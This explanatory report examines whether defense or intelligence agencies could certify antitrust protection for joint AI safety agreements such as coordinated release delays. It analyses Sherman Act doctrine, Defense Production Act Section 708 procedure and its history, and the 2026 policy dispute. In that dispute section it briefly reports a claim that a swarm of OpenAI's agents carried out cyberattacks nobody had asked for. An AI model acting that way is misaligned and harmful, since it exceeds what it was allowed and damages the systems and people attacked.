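# Defense and intelligence agencies as certifiers of antitrust exemptions for AI safety agreements

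## Why AI safety agreements might need a certifier

In an AI safety agreement, competing AI developers agree to share risk information, test models jointly, or delay or limit training or release for safety reasons. In the United States, such agreements fall under antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. Since at least 2024, AI developers and some legal scholars have argued that fear of antitrust liability discourages cooperation on safety, including cooperation that courts would probably allow. One possible remedy is certification, in which a government official gives the participants antitrust protection by deciding in writing that their particular agreement meets legal conditions.

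The choice of certifier matters because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) know competition law, while defense and intelligence agencies may know more about what an adversary could do with an AI model. Much of what those agencies know is secret. Whether they would make good certifiers depends first on how antitrust law currently treats AI safety agreements.

### Two agreements under the Sherman Act

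Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation requires an agreement. A lab that decides independently to hold back its model is unlikely to violate Section 1, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a survey by a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk. If two labs promise each other to hold back their models, that promise is an agreement, and Section 1 could apply.

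Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which means they look at the facts of the market and weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. They apply the per se rule to a narrower group of agreements, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. These are automatically illegal, and the court does not consider the companies' reasons for them.

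Suppose two labs test their newest models for the ability to help with biological weapons and exchange reports on the results. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the labs would have a respectable case, since each learns about dangers it might have missed and both go on competing. OpenAI and Anthropic did something close to this in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models already on the market, though, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have done so for fear of regulators. A report on an unreleased model can also reveal how good the product is and when it will ship, which is the kind of information rivals are not supposed to trade.

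Suppose the same two labs agree to delay their next releases by three months, until both models have adequate safeguards. This is formally an agreement to restrict output, so the per se rule may apply. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint delay works only if the labs commit to it, notify each other of failed tests, verify compliance and punish defection, and that each of these features is evidence of an agreement in restraint of trade. The arrangement is easier to defend if each lab signs a separate contract with a shared outside auditor, but the difficulty remains because one lab's failed test still delays another lab's product.

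Courts might not apply the per se rule to a joint delay in AI development. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply it to an output restriction because the product could not exist without some agreement between the teams. Courts have also hesitated to apply the rule to types of arrangement they had little experience with, and they have no experience with AI pauses. But a joint delay may still be illegal under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that customers consider safety when choosing what to buy, so competition already promotes it.

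That reasoning may not apply to AI. A customer who buys a badly designed bridge has a strong interest in its safety, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have bought anything from the lab. Felstead thinks a court might therefore be more lenient about delays that follow from monitored tests. The argument is serious, but no lab's lawyer can guarantee that a court would accept it.

Losing an antitrust suit would be expensive for the labs. The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal cases, and the FTC can bring civil ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the proven loss (treble damages) plus legal fees. If customers showed that a joint delay had cost them $50 million, the labs would owe $150 million, and the plaintiffs could collect the whole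 sum from either lab. The loss from a product arriving three months late would be hard to quantify, which reduces the labs' risk somewhat, but they would learn by how much only after years of litigation.

### What certification adds

The government has several ways to reassure companies, and they differ in whom they bind.

| Instrument | What the government does | What the companies get |
|---|---|---|
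| Guidance | The Justice Department and the FTC describe how they view a type of conduct | A general idea of federal enforcement policy |
| Business review letter (Justice Department) or advisory opinion (FTC) | The agency responds to a question about one proposed arrangement | A statement of the agency's present view, which it can revise |
| Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The agencies receive a filing about a joint venture | The rule of reason, and single instead of treble damages, but no cover for limits on output |
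| Statutory exemption | Congress removes a class of conduct from antitrust law | Protection, if a court later agrees that the conduct fits the class |
| Certification | An official approves one agreement under a statute | Protection for conduct within the approved terms |

Guidance and letters from the antitrust agencies leave private plaintiffs and the states free to sue. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Companies remained nervous, and in December 2015 Congress passed an exemption. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* presents this as the model for AI, though it concedes that the exemption may not have changed much in what the law allowed and that its main effect was certainty. The article was written by people who helped develop a bill of this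 kind, so it is advocacy as well as analysis. It adds that business review letters and advisory opinions often take months, which is too slow for a lab that has just found a dangerous flaw that its rivals' models may share.

The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, so AI developers lack even that guidance. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry on the subject, and several submissions asked them to address AI safety.

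With certification, an official examines an agreement before the companies act on it and can demand changes, set an end date or refuse. Under a statutory exemption like the one for cybersecurity, companies decide for themselves that their conduct qualifies, and a court may later disagree. Certification takes time, and its results depend heavily on how good the official's judgment is. The certifier need not be an antitrust agency. Under the Export Trading Company Act of 1982, the Secretary of Commerce issues certificates for joint export activities with the Attorney General's agreement, and Section 708 of the Defense Production Act protects approved agreements between competitors made for national defense.

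The approval has to follow the procedure Congress set. The leading case is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). In the mid-1930s major oil companies in the Midwest bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners to keep it from lowering the market price. When the government prosecuted them, they replied that federal officials had known of the buying and encouraged it. This defense had some basis, because the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 had offered antitrust protection to industry codes that the president approved, and officials were then trying to raise oil prices. But the companies had never obtained the formal approval that the act required for the buying programs. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that even if officials had known of the programs and "winked at them or tacitly approved them", it would have made no difference.

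Suppose an intelligence official privately warns two AI labs that their next models could help an enemy break into power grids, and urges them to wait. Each lab can decide on its own to wait without violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act. But if the labs agree with each other to wait, the official's encouragement gives them no immunity, no matter how senior the official or how sound the warning, because only a statute can grant it.

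### The exemption dispute of 2026

The question became a public dispute in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress; and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination between companies was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

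Other companies were divided on the legal point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian lab Cohere, objected to the idea of an exemption, saying that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such a technology "behind an antitrust waiver". Altman's remark is a fair warning against exaggerating the problem, since companies can do much safety work without an agreement, but the joint delay would still require one.

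The government first responded publicly on September 15, when FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University that companies asking for new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time are asking for protection from challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson gave this as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He does not oppose every form of reassurance, since he dissented when the FTC withdrew its collaboration guidelines in 2024. By early October the criticism was harsher. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that keep newcomers out. Outside the government, *How to Govern the Pacing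 of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismissed the request as "a ruse".

On September 21, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described an antitrust suit by private plaintiffs over an alleged slowdown.

Earlier, senators had for a time secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Members of Congress often attach unrelated measures to that bill because it passes every year, so using it does not imply a role for the military.

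In November, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption for AI safety agreements. The most common answer was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance from the agencies. Some experts thought existing law was sufficient, and at least one would accept an exemption. Several said business review letters were the right tool, and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another warned that agencies lack both the mandate and the expertise to weigh harm to competition against other kinds of benefit, and that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids them from doing so.

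The canvass is a useful record of arguments but a weak measure of opinion, because the Chamber quoted the experts anonymously and did not say how many had replied. The Chamber also offered them a choice between no exemption and "an exemption or guidance", so it did not ask about certification. Certification avoids one of the experts' complaints, that Congress would write a single rule for every case, but it is open to another, because a certifier has to do the balancing that one expert thought agencies unfit to do.

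*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements, including speed limits on AI that improves itself and a wider pacing of development. If Congress ordered labs to stop at a given level of danger, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Certification matters before such a law exists, and for dangers that its drafters fail to foresee.

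### The case for a security certifier

The proposals in this debate rely mainly on Congress and the antitrust agencies. Felstead's reforms depend on Congress, the Justice Department and the FTC. A bill Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 would have companies notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. Neither proposal names a defense or intelligence agency as certifier. Somebody may have proposed one elsewhere, but for now the idea rests on precedents, above all Section 708, rather than a detailed plan.

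There is still a good case for a certifier. A joint delay deserves protection only if the danger is real, and Ferguson's suspicion is hard to answer because the labs that want the delay are also the main source of evidence for the danger. Unlike antitrust lawyers, government weapons scientists can tell whether a model gives meaningful help with a nerve agent or merely repeats a textbook. Some of the knowledge needed to judge this is classified. A certifier with its own evidence could reject a request that used safety as a pretext, and could approve a delay for a danger that no company can describe in public.

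Estimating the harm from a delay also depends partly on intelligence. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6. On those figures, a three-month delay by every American lab could use up between half and three quarters of the lead. But the lead has shrunk partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of someone else's. If Chinese labs depend heavily on distillation, a coordinated delay in general release, with early access only for trusted partners, might preserve the lead. To judge which outcome is more likely, a certifier would have to know what Chinese labs are doing, which is the kind of information intelligence agencies collect.

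The first of three objections to this is secrecy. If a certifier relies on classified evidence, the customers and rivals harmed by an agreement may never learn why the companies stopped competing, and a court may be unable to check those reasons. Gomez's complaint about rules made behind a waiver would then be stronger, because the reasons for the waiver would be hidden too.

Security agencies also lack experience in judging competition. An agreement can address a real danger and still be too broad. It might last six months when two would be enough, or its terms might favor the largest labs and shut out small ones. The Frontier Model Forum has no startups among its members, so an agreement developed through its existing contacts would leave out the companies that a bad agreement would hurt most. Antitrust staff routinely look for this kind of harm, which a weapons scientist has no particular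 reason to notice.

The remaining objection is that the certifier would have military priorities of its own. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, wants capable AI for its own use and wants the United States to stay ahead of China. It might refuse to certify a delay that slowed a system it was waiting for. Or it might approve one that kept a model from the public while the military went on using it, which would make the safety agreement work more like a procurement arrangement.

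## How the Defense Production Act certifies agreements between competitors

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Most of its powers concern contracts and money. The president can make companies put defense orders first, and can offer loans and purchase commitments to expand production. Section 708 covers cooperation between companies that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. It is the nearest existing model for a security certifier, because a defense agency can convene competitors, work out an agreement with them and certify it. But the agency needs the Attorney General's consent before it approaches the companies, and again before their agreement takes effect.

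The president once had much more freedom to grant immunity. The original section 708 let the president immunize companies for anything they did or declined to do at the president's request under a voluntary agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). In 1975 Congress replaced that power with a formal procedure and a defense that companies must prove in court. It amended both in 1991, and the procedure again in 2009. The current text is section 4558 of title 50 of the U.S. Code.

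### Before the agency approaches the companies

The process begins with a finding that conditions exist which "may pose a direct threat to the national ...". The word "may" makes this a fairly low bar, since nobody has to find that an attack is likely. The Act also defines national defense broadly. Its definition, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure.

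After making the finding, the president may consult representatives of industry and other interests about voluntary agreements "to help provide for the national defense". Until 2009, an agreement had to serve defense through preparedness programs and through expanding production beyond what civilians needed. A promise to hold back a product would have fit that requirement poorly. Congress removed the requirement that year, although the section's heading still refers to the expansion of production capacity.

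The president can delegate this authority, but only to officials whom the Senate has confirmed. The head of the Department of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the CIA all hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so Section 708 does not exclude an intelligence agency, though the president would still have to delegate the authority to it. A 2012 executive order made a standing delegation, and in March 2020 President Trump separately delegated the authority to the Secretaries of Health and Human Services and of Homeland Security for the pandemic.

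The official who receives the authority must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before consulting anyone in industry. The official also needs the Attorney General's prior approval for the industry consultations, and the Attorney General must consult the FTC before giving it. The Attorney General can therefore stop the process before any company is consulted, but the FTC can only object.

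If an intelligence official privately urges two AI labs to wait and the labs then agree with each other to do so, the official's informal encouragement gives them no protection under *Socony-Vacuum*. Section 708 offers a lawful way to make such an agreement, but the official has to go to the Justice Department and the FTC before approaching the labs.

### Writing the agreement in government meetings

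Section 708 also requires the delegated official to issue rules, with the Attorney General's approval, on how companies may develop and carry out agreements. An agency that needed new rules would ordinarily wait at least two months, because the Act calls for 30 days of public comment and Section 708 requires the rules to be published at least 30 days before they take effect. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) already has rules that distinguish between FEMA and the agreement's "sponsor", which suggests that another agency could sponsor an agreement under FEMA's rules.

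The companies then develop the agreement at meetings chaired by the sponsoring agency's official or a delegate. The Attorney General and the FTC chairman take part or send delegates. The government must publish the time, place and subject of each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead. Outsiders may submit written views, and may attend unless the official closes the meeting on a ground that federal open-meetings law allows. The chair sends a full verbatim transcript to the Attorney General and the FTC, and sends any resulting agreement to them and to Congress. The public can inspect both, except for classified information, trade secrets and other material that certain FOIA exemptions cover.

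These requirements are heavy because competitors who meet to discuss a shared danger can easily move on to prices, customers or launch dates. A transcript deters that and gives antitrust staff a record to check. Lawyers from the antitrust agencies are also present and can interrupt.

The companies also cannot draft the agreement by themselves beforehand. The antitrust defense covers the development stage only if the agreement was "initiated by the President", which in practice means by the president's delegate. If three AI labs privately negotiated a joint delay and then took the finished text to the Department of War, they would have no defense under Section 708 for those negotiations, even if the department then started a proper process on the same subject.

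The ten-day and seven-day periods can probably overlap, so an agency with rules in place could hold a first meeting within two weeks if the Attorney General approves promptly. However, Section 708 sets no deadline for that approval or for the decisions that follow the meetings.

### The two decisions

An agreement takes effect only after two officials have each made a written decision. The sponsoring agency's official approves the agreement and certifies that it is necessary to help provide for the national defense. The official also sends a copy to Congress, which does not have to vote on it. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, finds that the agreement's purpose "may not reasonably be achieved" through an agreement with less anticompetitive effects, or without any agreement.

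For the competition finding, the Attorney General must compare the proposed agreement with less restrictive agreements and with having no agreement. Suppose the Department of War wants five AI labs to delay the release of any model that passes a certain test of cyberattack skill. The Attorney General would have to ask whether a less restrictive agreement would work, such as a shorter delay, or a delay in general release that still let each lab sell to vetted customers. The other question is whether the labs might delay release without an agreement if the department showed each of them the evidence separately. If either alternative would reasonably achieve the purpose, the agreement cannot go into force.

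The sponsor decides whether the agreement is necessary, and the Attorney General decides whether there is a way less harmful to competition, but neither has an express duty to weigh the security benefit against the harm to competition. An agreement could therefore satisfy both tests and still do the public more harm than good, if the danger were modest and no milder measure would deal with it. A sponsor may consider the harm before calling an agreement necessary, and an Attorney General may find ways to resist an agreement that does more harm than good. But Section 708 treats the sponsor's judgment about the danger as the starting point, and so largely avoids the balancing of safety against competition that one of the Chamber of Commerce's experts thought antitrust agencies unfit to do.

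That makes the sponsor's evidence important, but the public may not see much of it. The Attorney General must publish the competition finding in the Federal Register. The sponsor must put its certification in writing, but has to publish it only when the agreement is renewed.

A plan of action, which is a documented method for carrying out an existing voluntary agreement, needs the same two decisions. Congress extended the requirement to plans in 1991. Companies can settle general terms in an agreement and add specific measures later in a plan. For example, five labs with an approved agreement on joint testing might adopt a plan of action for delaying one dangerous type of model. The plan would need its own certification and competition finding.

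### Monitoring, renewal and termination

A voluntary agreement lasts five years. In 2009, Congress lengthened the term from two years. The sponsoring official and the Attorney General must make their decisions again just before the agreement expires to extend it for another five years. In AI, a danger that justified a delay may disappear within months as safeguards improve or foreign developers catch up, but the parties can write a shorter term into the agreement.

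While the agreement runs, the Attorney General and the FTC chairman have to monitor it. They check that it serves its defense purpose, follows the rules and keeps to its terms, and they have a general duty to protect competition and prevent anticompetitive effects. Section 708 gives them several means of doing so:

- Participants must keep minutes, transcripts and other records, and must let the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC inspect and copy them.
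- A federal employee must attend every meeting to carry out the agreement, and the sponsor must notify both antitrust agencies and Congress in advance.
- Participants must be "reasonably representative" of their industry or the relevant part of it.
- The sponsor reports to Congress and the president every year on what each agreement has contributed, and the Attorney General reports every year on studies of the agreements and their effects on competition.

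The representation requirement is a weak safeguard against a few large labs writing terms to suit themselves. "The appropriate industry or segment" could mean all AI developers or only the handful that train the most capable models, and an agency that chose the narrower reading could leave out every startup.

Either the Attorney General or the sponsoring official can terminate or modify the agreement at any time, in writing, after consulting the other and the FTC chairman. Neither needs the other's consent. The companies immediately lose antitrust protection for anything they do afterwards, but keep it for what they did while the agreement was in force. If the Attorney General ended a joint release delay on a Monday, the labs could defend their conduct up to Monday but would have to decide on their releases independently from then on.

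The Attorney General's power to cancel an agreement is the strongest check on a sponsor that becomes biased toward its own agreement. It also makes the antitrust protection less secure than its five-year term implies. For example, a lab might reorganize its release schedule around an agreement that a new Attorney General then cancels.

### What the antitrust defense covers

The protection is legally a defense, although the FTC describes it as a "limited antitrust exemption". Immunity would prevent liability from the start, whereas companies relying on a defense carry the burden of proof and may have to go through part or all of a lawsuit before a court accepts it.

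A company has to prove that it acted while developing a government-initiated agreement or carrying out an approved one, and that it complied with Section 708, the regulations and the agreement's terms. If it was carrying out an agreement, its conduct must have been specified in the approved text or within its scope, so precise drafting helps. For example, if an agreement lets labs exchange the results of biological weapons tests, an engineer who also mentions a model's launch date has probably gone outside it.

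The defense is also unavailable unless the president or the president's delegate "has authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. This condition is unusual because the companies cannot meet it themselves. If the Department of War certified a joint delay and then stopped supervising it, the labs could lose their defense even if they followed every term. They would therefore have good reason to insist on regular government supervision and to keep evidence of it.

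Section 708 does not define active supervision, a phrase the Supreme Court also uses in cases on private conduct under state regulation. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), a case about Oregon doctors who had used a hospital's review process against a competitor, the Court required state officials to have and exercise the power to review particular anticompetitive acts and disapprove those that did not fit state policy. Congress added the condition to Section 708 three years later, so a court might well borrow that test. An official would then have to examine each decision to start, extend or end a joint delay, and reading an annual summary would probably not be enough.

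FEMA's rules require the sponsor to initiate or approve in advance each meeting at which participants make decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. FEMA's 2020 draft for a pandemic agreement went further and limited the antitrust defense to acts that a designated FEMA official oversaw and approved.

A company loses the defense if its opponent shows that the company acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". The U.S. Code places this burden on the party bringing the case, although the Service lists the absence of such a purpose among the things companies must show. Who has the burden of proof could decide a close case. A customer suing over a joint delay would need evidence of the lab's motives, such as internal messages about using the agreement to keep a startup's cheaper model off the market.

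Before 1991 the defense applied to any "act or omission to act", but it now applies to an "action taken", which may matter for agreements to withhold or delay a release. FEMA's pandemic draft still used the older wording. A plaintiff could argue that failing to release a model is an omission, and that Congress removed omissions from the defense. This argument is probably weak, because an antitrust suit over a joint delay would challenge the agreement, and making and following an agreement are actions. Drafters could reduce the risk by listing the delay as a specific action that each participant agrees to take.

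The defense gives broader protection than any letter from the antitrust agencies can. It applies in civil and criminal cases, against private plaintiffs as well as the government, and under federal antitrust law and "any similar law of any State". It probably does not cover claims under state consumer protection laws, which generally prohibit fraud, deception and unfair business practices. Some commentators think these claims are similar enough to antitrust claims for the defense to apply. The Congressional Research Service doubts this, because Section 708 defines antitrust law to include unfair methods of competition but not unfair or deceptive acts. The gap matters in practice because plaintiffs can bring both kinds of claim together, as a court allowed in litigation over generic drug prices.

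Section 708 also gives a company a defense against a suit for breach of contract if the main cause of the breach was something the company did during an emergency to carry out an approved agreement. The company must still limit the other side's losses as far as possible. A lab that had promised a business customer a new model by June might use this defense if an approved agreement delayed the model, but only if a court accepted that the delay took place in an emergency.

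### The exception for damaged critical infrastructure

In 2009 Congress added a faster route, in subsection (c)(3), for use after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". The president must determine that a specific agreement or plan of action is necessary to meet the defense needs resulting from the event, and cannot delegate this determination.

The exception then frees the sponsoring official from having to consult the Attorney General and the FTC ten days before approaching industry. The president must still publish the rule and the meeting notice as soon as practicable, but the requirements of 30 days' advance publication for rules and seven days' notice for meetings no longer apply.

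The other requirements still apply. The official needs the Attorney General's approval before consulting the companies, and the Attorney General must speak to the FTC before granting it. The antitrust agencies therefore hear about the plan anyway, and the official mainly gains time. The meetings need a government chair and a transcript. The agreement needs both the necessity certification and the competition finding, and the companies need active supervision to keep their defense.

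For AI, the more serious limit is that the exception applies only after a damaging event. If a swarm of AI agents shut down a regional power grid, the president could plausibly use the exception to bring the labs together within days. On the natural reading of the text, a test showing that an unreleased model could shut down a grid would not qualify, because nothing has yet been degraded. The government therefore could not use this fast route when a capability finding would be most useful, which is when it knows of a danger before any damage has happened.

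### Whether Section 708 expires

Section 708 is exempt from the Defense Production Act's sunset clause, under which most of the Act expires in December 2026. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* has exempted Section 708 by number since 1971, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists it among four provisions that are not subject to the sunset. News reports have nonetheless treated the whole Act as about to end, including *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), whose headline on September 18, 2026, gave the expiry as December.

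Congress has repeatedly moved the expiration date for the rest of the Act. The expiring provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived them until January 30, 2026, then extended them to September 30 in the annual defense policy act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), draft text for a stopgap spending law, changed that date to December 11. The stopgap became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*, reported that negotiators still had no deal on what would follow as of December 7, four days before the deadline.

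A lapse on December 11 would leave Section 708 in force but end the Act's definition of "national defense," which is in a section that the sunset clause does not exempt. An official who made a new finding of a threat to the national defense during a lapse would be using a term that the Act no longer defined. A court would probably still apply Congress's definition, but an opponent of the agreement would have another argument against it.

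A provision from 1975 denies any immunity for conduct after "the expiration or repeal" of the Act. If the rest of the Act lapsed, Section 708 and three other provisions would survive, so the better view is that the Act as a whole would not have expired. A cautious sponsor might still prefer to wait for Congress to renew the lapsed provisions before certifying a new agreement.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

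The U.S. House of Representatives' pending *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688, 2026) would rewrite part of the procedure, mainly the stage in which companies write an agreement. It would not change the two decisions, the antitrust defense, or the defense's supervision condition. The bill would also move the Act's sunset to September 30, 2031, and renumber Section 708 as Section 308, which would remain exempt from the sunset.

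| Requirement | Current procedure | Exception in (c)(3) | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor consults the Attorney General and FTC before approaching industry | At least ten days before | Waived | Kept, with no minimum period |
| Attorney General approves the approach to industry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public notice of meetings to write the agreement | Seven days before | As soon as practicable | Removed from the section |
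| Government chair, antitrust officials and transcript at those meetings | Yes | Yes | Removed from the section |
| Necessity certification and competition finding | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Active supervision | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Agencies could keep the deleted safeguards in their own rules, and the bill would not automatically repeal FEMA's present rules. The statute would also keep its safeguards for meetings to carry out an approved agreement. But a defense agency writing new rules would have much more freedom over how companies draft an agreement. It could ask the Attorney General to approve rules that let companies negotiate without antitrust lawyers present. The Attorney General would then have to make the competition finding without having heard which milder options the companies had discussed and rejected.

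The exception for damaged infrastructure refers to publication requirements that the bill would delete, and the U.S. House of Representatives text does not correct the references. The bill would also send any civil action "challenging an action taken under this Act" to a single appeals court, the D.C. Circuit. This provision would cover a challenge to a certification, but it is unclear whether it would also cover a customer's antitrust suit against companies that relied on the certification. A defendant would have good reason to argue that it does.

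The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill on April 15 by 41 votes to 0. The Congressional Research Service recorded that nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August. The sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio, offered the bill's text in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On December 7, members of Congress were still waiting for the defense bill's final text.

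## What defense-sponsored agreements have done since 1950

Since the Korean War, federal agencies have used Section 708 to let competitors cooperate on tanks, bank loans, oil, cargo ships, medical supplies and nuclear fuel. Most of these agreements helped the government get more of something or send scarce supplies where officials thought they mattered most. In one early program, lenders agreed to limit credit. No known agreement restrained the development of a technology, so a joint delay by AI labs would be a new use of the law.

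### Weapons, credit and oil under immunity

Officials used Section 708 heavily at first. Within a year of the Act's passage in September 1950, the government had approved 30 voluntary agreements, including some with makers of tanks, artillery shells and tactical trucks, according to *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements* (Toto, Sigillito and Gidley, 2020), a briefing by lawyers at White & Case. Companies still had full immunity, so joining an agreement carried little legal risk. This record shows how fast officials can move when the procedure is light, but it is poor evidence that the agreements worked, because a country at war and spending heavily on arms would have produced more weapons anyway.

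In March 1951 the Federal Reserve launched the Program for Voluntary Credit Restraint under Section 708 to limit inflation while the country rearmed. Banks, insurance companies and investment banks agreed to screen their loans and turn down borrowers who wanted money for speculation or other purposes that served neither defense nor essential civilian needs. This is the closest precedent for a joint delay, since rivals agreed to refuse business for a public purpose. But each lender still made its own decision on each loan, the lenders had an immunity that no longer exists, and the Federal Reserve suspended the program in 1952, after little more than a year.

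The oil companies made their agreements in response to sudden shortages. Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951, and its exports soon stopped. Nineteen American oil companies joined an agreement sponsored by the Petroleum Administration for Defense, an Interior Department agency. They shared information about supplies and tankers, and sent oil from other countries to Iran's former customers. Within about a year the Justice Department was investigating several of the same companies as an alleged international cartel.

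In August 1956, after Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal, American oil companies formed the Middle East Emergency Committee to plan how they would reroute oil if the canal closed. It closed in early November, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. The companies had a plan and Europe was short of oil, but President Eisenhower kept the committee from starting work until the end of the month, when Britain and France had agreed to withdraw their troops. He put pressure on these allies by controlling when the protected agreement could begin.

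American oil prices rose in January 1957, and the Justice Department prosecuted 29 oil companies for fixing them. A federal judge acquitted the companies in 1960. The charges concerned prices inside the United States, not the rerouting of oil to Europe, so the case did little to settle how far Section 708 protected its participants.

### Why Congress replaced immunity with a defense

By 1975 Congress considered the original immunity too broad. The Senate committee that reviewed the law wanted to "balance" the interests in competition and national defense, and it wrote that Congress should grant immunity only in language that "limits and narrows" the exemption. A legal defense replaced the immunity, and companies using it had to prove, among other things, that they had acted in good faith.

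In 1991 Congress replaced this demand, which a House committee had called "unique, vague and unreasonably difficult", with the present exception for companies that set out to violate antitrust law. Toto and colleagues consider the current defense stronger than the 1975 version for this reason. The same amendments partly offset that gain by requiring active supervision.

New agreements have become rare. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed seven agencies in its June 2025 report, *Defense Production Act*, and found that only FEMA had established a new voluntary agreement since 2018. The heavier procedure may have discouraged other agencies, but 1951 is an unfair comparison because the government was then mobilizing much of the economy for war.

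### Ships and tankers on standby

The Maritime Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, runs the two standing agreements. The larger one covers cargo ships. The agency published its text in *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement* (1997), renewed it every two years until Congress lengthened the term, and most recently extended it to October 2029, according to the agency's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement; Extension and Modification*.

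Under the 1997 text, American shipping companies commit ships, containers and related services that the military can call on in a war or another emergency. The military first asks for volunteers. If too few volunteer, it can activate the commitments in up to three stages, with the Secretary of Defense's approval. The companies plan for this in peacetime, in a group that the Maritime Administration and the military's Transportation Command co-chair and in which maritime labor is represented. Nobody may use the meetings to negotiate contracts.

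Once an emergency begins, carriers can also share space on ships, use each other's terminals and coordinate the movement of vessels, so that their commercial customers lose less service. Each arrangement needs its own certification and competition finding before the antitrust defense covers it. Carriers can apply at any time, so they can settle the legal questions before they need the ships.

Joining is less voluntary than the name implies. A carrier that wants the Defense Department's peacetime cargo must commit at least half of its US-flag capacity to the third stage, and carriers that receive certain federal subsidies must take part. Because carriers have a commercial reason to stay, their long membership is weak evidence that the agreement works well. One useful check is that the Maritime Administration reviews every year whether the commitments in the first two stages would seriously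 harm commercial shipping. If it finds that they would, the military must reduce them or explain why it will not.

The tanker agreement applies much the same idea to ships that carry fuel. The Maritime Administration's *Revisions to the Voluntary Tanker Agreement* (2007) proposed replacing a text from 1983. The resulting version expired in 2013, and the agency did not publish a successor until its *Renewal of the Voluntary Tanker Agreement Program* (2022). The military went nine years without a tanker agreement, which suggests that it regarded the agreement as insurance rather than something it relied on every day.

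The agency asked for public comments on the new draft and received six, from three shipping companies, a trade association, a member of the Navy League and an employee of Transportation Command. Four of the six wanted participants to have incentives such as priority for peacetime government cargo, and the agency confirmed that participants would have them. Nobody wrote on behalf of the businesses that would have to compete for the remaining tankers in an emergency. Publishing a draft gives outsiders a chance to object, but the people an agreement might harm may not notice the draft or think it worth their time to respond.

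The tanker agreement also limits how companies share competitively sensitive information, and a similar rule could suit AI labs exchanging test results. Companies do not ordinarily give such information directly to each other. If the planning committee needs them to, its government chairs must supervise the exchange closely and limit what the recipients do with the data.

### Medical supplies for COVID-19

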